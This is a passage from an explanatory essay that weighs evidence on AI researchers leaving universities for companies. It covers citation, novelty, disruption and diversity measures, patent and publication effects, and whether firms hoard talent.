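Another possibility is that the move itself has little effect. Companies may hire researchers who are about to have a big success, perhaps because they have seen their unpublished work. Citations would then jump soon after the move and fade as that work aged, wherever the researcher worked. Matching on past records can't rule this out, because the stayers had similar records but may not have been close to a breakthrough. The authors acknowledge that they have no data on salaries or on people's reasons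 for moving.

The public can still lose when a professor moves to industry, because the professor stops supervising students and may drop research that no company would pay for. Citation ranks measure neither loss. But companies also give away a good deal. Google and Facebook maintain the most popular free software for building AI models, and Mateos-Garcia and Klinger write that academics have much to learn from industry teams about sharing code and data. The study provides good evidence that influential researchers were leaving for companies in growing numbers, but much weaker evidence that public knowledge suffered as a result.

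### Policy advice

The authors recommend that governments strengthen public AI research with more funding, better equipment for universities, and support for research questions that companies neglect.

How well the first two would work depends on why researchers leave. Public computing centres could keep some of those who leave because universities lack computing power, but new equipment would do little to keep those who leave for higher pay. Akcigit and colleagues found that the top 1% of publishing scientists in US industry earn $1.5 million a year more than comparable academics. The 2021 study can't separate these motives. Better equipment could still be worth buying for the researchers who stay, since it would make them less dependent on companies.

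The case for funding neglected questions is stronger because it doesn't depend on researchers turning down jobs at companies like Google. In the study, 89% of the researchers stayed in academia, and a funder could pay them to work on problems with little commercial value. Mateos-Garcia and Klinger suggest backing projects outside mainstream deep learning, accepting that some will fail, and creating benchmarks that account for a model's energy use. They also warn that officials often lack the expertise to choose which technologies to support.

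## The 2025 follow-up and the independent evidence

Jurowetzki and Hain returned to the subject with Kevin Wirtz and Stefano Bianchini in *The private sector is hoarding AI researchers* (2025), published in *AI & Society*. They found that leading researchers had moved to companies in significant numbers over the past decade, especially to the big technology firms. Young, highly cited academics at top institutions were the most likely to move. After researchers moved to industry, their papers tended to be less novel and have less impact.

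The data come from OpenAlex, but published accounts differ on the sample size. *Is Innovation Becoming Less Disruptive?* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a catalogue of 105 studies, lists 1.7 million papers and 143,000 researchers from 2000 to 2021. In their Nature essay *Why Sky-High Pay for AI Researchers Is Bad for the Future of Science*, Nathan Sanders and Bruce Schneier (2026) mention nearly seven million papers. Perhaps the smaller figure covers only AI papers and the larger one a wider set, but none of these writers explains what they counted. The study includes more than twice as many researchers as the 2021 one.

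### Novelty and disruption

The 2021 study measured influence only by citations, while the 2025 study also covers novelty and disruption. Novelty and disruption can each be measured in several ways, so the 2025 study's measures may differ in detail from the common ones explained here.

Researchers usually measure a paper's novelty from its references. *Faculty mobility reallocates research capacity within persistent institutional hierarchies* (2026), a study of professors who change universities, takes every pair of subject categories among the works a paper cites and checks how often earlier papers combined them. A paper that cites work on neural networks, statistics and fish behaviour has three pairs. Neural networks and statistics often appear together, but few papers combine either with fish behaviour, so the paper would get a fairly high score. The score is weak evidence of quality,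 because an odd combination can be useless and a researcher can change a field by making a familiar method work much better.

Disruption depends on what later authors cite. The standard index is:

disruption = (a − b) ÷ (a + b + c)

Here a is the number of later papers that cite the work but none of its sources, b is the number that cite both, and c is the number that cite only the sources. If a is 6, b is 2 and c is 2, the score is (6 − 2) ÷ 10 = 0.4. A score of 1 means that all of these later papers cite the work and none cite its sources. The score is negative if most papers that cite the work also cite its sources.

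The index can be misleading in AI because some sources are cited so often. Suppose 60 later papers cite only the work, 20 cite both the work and its sources, and 100,000 cite only its sources, which include the paper that introduced the transformer. The score is then 40 ÷ 100,080, or about 0.0004. If a researcher joins a company and starts working on language models, her scores could therefore collapse because of her new topic, even if her work is as original as before.

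Most of the studies that Wu and colleagues catalogued found that science is becoming less disruptive, so the disruption scores of many researchers who left universities would probably have fallen even if they had stayed. A fair test therefore has to compare them with similar academics over the same years. AI may be an exception, though, as one study in the catalogue found that AI research became more disruptive after 2014.

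### Did the citation gain disappear?

In the 2021 study, researchers who joined companies at first rose in the citation rankings, which seems to contradict the finding of lower impact. But that advantage shrank every year, and Wu and colleagues quote a very similar result from the 2025 study, that the longer people stay in industry, the less cited, disruptive and novel their work becomes. Researchers' citations can fall while they keep an advantage over similar academics.

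However, the abstract of the 2025 study reports reduced impact after the move and does not mention an initial gain. A longer observation period wouldn't explain the difference, because in the 2021 estimates the early gain outweighs the later decline over the whole period. So either the abstract refers to the decline over time, or the gain did not appear in the new data. The two studies used different databases and may have measured impact differently.

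### "100 times more likely"

In their Nature essay, Sanders and Schneier cite the 2025 study as finding that very highly cited researchers with about five years' experience were 100 times as likely to leave for a company within a year as those with ten years' experience and average citations. They therefore argue that universities should stop competing for star researchers on pay and spend the money on graduate students and postdocs instead.

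The figure comes from a model and compares two groups that differ in both experience and citations. To illustrate with made-up numbers, if being highly cited made a move 20 times more likely, and being five years rather than ten into a career made it 5 times more likely, the combined ratio would be 20 × 5 = 100, far more than either difference would produce alone.

The ratio also implies that at most 1% of the veterans leave each year, since a higher rate would require more than 100% of the young stars to leave. If 0.05% of the veterans left in a given year, 5% of the young stars would, so the figure is compatible with nearly all of the young stars staying at their universities that year.

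US employment records show a much smaller difference by age alone. Akcigit and colleagues found that 6.6% of academic AI researchers under 40 left for industry in 2021, about twice the rate for all ages. This supports the claim that younger researchers are more likely to leave, and gives a better idea of how common such moves are.

### People who stop publishing

Akcigit and colleagues linked the publications of 42,000 AI researchers to US Census Bureau records of their jobs and pay. These records showed where researchers worked even if they had stopped publishing. By 2019, 68% of the researchers worked in industry, up from 48% in 2001, but industry's share of AI papers had risen only from 27% to 32%.

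In the 2021 study, by contrast, 89% of researchers stayed in academia, although both teams took their publications from Microsoft Academic Graph. A large part of the gap probably comes from people who stop publishing. If 40 of 100 researchers publishing at universities joined companies, but only 10 of them wrote papers there, payroll records would show all 40 moves. Publication records would show only 10, and the other 30 researchers would look like academics who hadn't published for a while.

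The studies also define their groups differently. Akcigit and colleagues cover only the United States, and they count any job outside higher education as industry, so hospital researchers are included along with Google engineers. Their AI researchers include people who wrote a paper or two as students and never wanted a research career. The 68% therefore doesn't mean that technology companies employ two-thirds of the people doing AI research.

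To see what happens after a move, they compared academics who went to industry with academics who changed universities. This is a better comparison than with people who stayed put, because everyone in it was willing to change jobs. Alongside the 65% fall in papers, the effect on patents three years after the move was:

e^1.84 ≈ 6.30, or 530% more patents a year

The percentage for patents is so large partly because few academics patent anything. The chance of patenting in a given year rose by only 6 percentage points, while the chance of publishing fell by 30. Still, this is more direct evidence of the privatisation of AI research than changes in citation rank are, because the researchers publish much less and more of what they disclose belongs to their employer.

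This also limits what the 2025 study can show about novelty, because its scores after a move cover only the papers that companies let researchers publish. A firm may well keep its most original work secret, in which case researchers' published work could look less novel even as they become more inventive. Or the people who keep publishing may work in the best research labs, in which case the average for everyone who moved would be even lower.

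### Accepted and rejected authors

Young, highly cited researchers could be more likely to leave academia because companies notice their papers, or because people who want company jobs choose popular topics. Miserocchi, Noray and Wu (2026), in *The Race between Academia and Industry for AI Researchers*, tried to separate these explanations with data from the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading AI conference that publishes its reviews and the papers it rejects.

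Acceptance at such conferences depends partly on luck. Reviewers at ICLR score papers from 1 to 10, and editors have a lot of discretion over papers with middling scores. In a 2014 experiment at NeurIPS, another top conference, 60% of accepted papers were rejected when a different editor handled them. Someone whose paper narrowly got in may therefore be very similar to someone whose paper narrowly missed.

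Miserocchi and colleagues studied about 18,000 authors who first submitted to ICLR between 2017 and 2020. They gave more weight to rejected authors who resembled the accepted ones in review scores, age, job history and earlier publications. They compared how many in each group joined Alphabet, Meta, Amazon, Apple, Microsoft or IBM. Acceptance raised the chance of joining one of these firms by about 3 percentage points after one year and by 4.5 to 6.7 points in the next two. The effect was strongest for students and postdocs, at 9.4 points after three years. Those who went to these firms were mainly men, while women with an accepted paper became more likely to get a tenure-track post, the usual route to a permanent professorship.

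This is good evidence that publishing a paper itself helps people get hired, although the groups were not perfectly matched, since accepted papers still scored 0.38 points higher on average after the weighting. The result also fits the 2025 finding about young, highly cited researchers. Firms can use papers to find talent early, often before a university could offer a permanent job.

To measure what people produce after they leave, which the ICLR comparison does not show, Miserocchi and colleagues compared a larger set of computer scientists who joined one of the six firms with those who took tenure-track posts. Five years later, the first group published 57% fewer papers a year relative to the second. The fall was 46% for AI and about 65% for other areas of computer science. They estimate that about 1,050 AI papers and 1,978 other papers go unwritten or unpublished each year as a result.

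Those totals are rough. People who later joined the firms were already publishing more and more before they left. The estimate is too high if they were doing so to get hired and would have slowed down anyway, and too low if they would have kept speeding up. New tenure-track professors also have an unusually strong reason to publish, since their jobs depend on it.

The result on impact is harder to reconcile with the 2025 study. In AI, researchers who joined the six firms became more likely to write a paper in the top tenth by citations, but in other areas they became less likely to. Average impact could still fall if they also published more papers that nobody cited. But for the first five years, the pattern in AI looks more like the initial gain from 2021 than a simple loss of influence. The fall in the number of papers is much better established, because two teams found it with different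 data and comparison groups.

### How good are company papers?

Comparisons of papers rather than people also suggest that companies do influential research. Gnewuch and Ruas found that AI papers funded by Big Tech have a higher citation impact than others. Liang, Zhuang and colleagues compared all-academic, all-company and mixed teams in *The complementary contributions of academia and industry to AI research* (2024). Papers by company teams were cited more and were more disruptive, while those by academic teams were more novel. None of the three kinds of team scored highest on both novelty and impact.

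The evidence is mixed. Liang and colleagues also describe earlier work in which papers by company researchers alone had less impact than papers by academics alone, while papers the two groups wrote together had more. University co-authors may account for much of the high average for company papers.

The 2025 study and Liang and colleagues can both be right, because the study follows people over time and Liang and colleagues compare teams. Company papers can be more disruptive than academic ones even if researchers become less disruptive when they join companies. Suppose the researchers who move have an average disruption score of 0.10 before they leave and 0.06 afterwards, while the average academic paper scores 0.03. Company papers would then be twice as disruptive as academic ones, even though the researchers' average score fell when they moved.

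Citation counts also depend partly on who is citing. Gnewuch and Ruas found that papers funded by Big Tech are more insular and cite recent work more heavily. If researchers at a few large firms mostly cite each other's latest papers, those papers will collect citations quickly even if no one else finds them useful.

The different strengths of companies and academics give some support to worries about an AI brain drain. Companies have the data and computers to develop an idea, but the idea may come from an academic who first connected two fields. If fewer people do that kind of work, company papers could remain highly cited for years before anyone noticed the loss.

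### Is AI research narrowing?

The claim that AI research is narrowing is separate from the claim that researchers are moving to companies. Companies could hire most AI researchers and let them work on a wide range of topics, or all the researchers could stay at universities and work on the same method.

In *A narrowing of AI research?*, Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Stathoulopoulos (2020) directly measured how the diversity of topics in AI papers changed. They analysed the text of papers on arXiv, a site where researchers post work before formal publication. Jurowetzki was not an author, though Mateos-Garcia and Stathoulopoulos worked with him on the 2021 study.

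Diversity depends on how evenly the papers are divided among topics and on how different those topics are. Rao–Stirling diversity, a standard measure, captures both. For each pair of topics, it multiplies their shares of the papers by the distance between them, and adds up the results. With two topics at a distance of 1, an even split gives 0.5 × 0.5 × 1 = 0.25, while a 90/10 split gives only 0.9 × 0.1 × 1 = 0.09. Two very similar topics would also give a low score, even if the papers were split evenly.

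Klinger and colleagues found that the diversity of AI research had stagnated in recent years. Research involving companies was less diverse than academic research but more influential. Company researchers concentrated on deep learning methods that need a lot of data and computing power. They did less work on other methods, ethics and social effects, and uses such as health.

Stagnation in diversity isn't the same as narrowing, so the answer to the question in their title is "not clearly". The result is a little surprising, because we might expect a field growing so fast to branch out. The difference between companies and universities is more worrying. If less varied research also has more influence, academics may follow it and make their own research less diverse. But that is a prediction, and a difference between the two groups at one time doesn't show that one is changing the other.

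In the study by Miserocchi and colleagues, computer scientists who joined a top firm cut back most on work outside AI. Within AI, their output fell most in core AI and computer vision and least in language processing. This suggests that such moves change which subjects get public research, but the study measures the balance between broad areas, not the variety of ideas within AI. In two studies that Wu and colleagues catalogued, AI papers became more disruptive after 2014, while AI patents became less disruptive over the past two decades. None of these newer studies shows whether the diversity of topics has fallen since 2020.

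### Are companies hoarding researchers?

If "hoarding" only means that companies have collected a lot of researchers, the evidence supports the title of the 2025 study fairly well. But the word also suggests that firms hire people partly to keep them away from rivals, which is a much stronger claim.

There could be a reason to do this. Suppose a researcher's work would earn her current employer $2 million a year, and the employer would lose another $1 million if she joined a competitor. It should be willing to pay her up to $3 million. If her work were worth $2.5 million to the competitor, she would be more productive there, but her employer could still outbid the competitor. She would be well paid, but everyone else would lose the extra value of her work.

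But this strategy is expensive. A firm gains little by hiring one researcher to weaken its rivals if those rivals can hire someone almost as good, and new researchers graduate every year. The firm would have to keep outbidding everyone for a large share of the best people, some of whom would get bored and leave. The strategy makes most sense for hiring the few researchers whose skills are very hard to replace.

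Neither records of job moves nor high pay can settle this. A hire looks the same in the records whatever the employer's motive, and high pay can also have more than one explanation. Sanders and Schneier mention a reported offer from Meta of $250 million over four years to one researcher. Meta might have expected his work to be worth that much, or it might have been paying partly to keep him from a competitor.

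Researchers' output after they are hired is more informative. The large rise in patents and the increase in highly cited AI papers suggest that companies mostly put researchers to work rather than paying many of them to sit idle. But a firm can want a researcher's work and also want to keep it from a rival. To detect the second motive, we would need to know whether firms pay more for a researcher whom a competitor is trying to hire than for an equally good one whom no competitor wants. Internal emails about hiring decisions would also help.

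The motive matters for competition policy, though it makes little difference to a university that has lost a professor. If firms are hiring researchers to block rivals, limits on such hiring could help smaller companies and make the field more productive. If they aren't, the same limits would mainly hold down researchers' pay and keep them out of jobs where they could do more.
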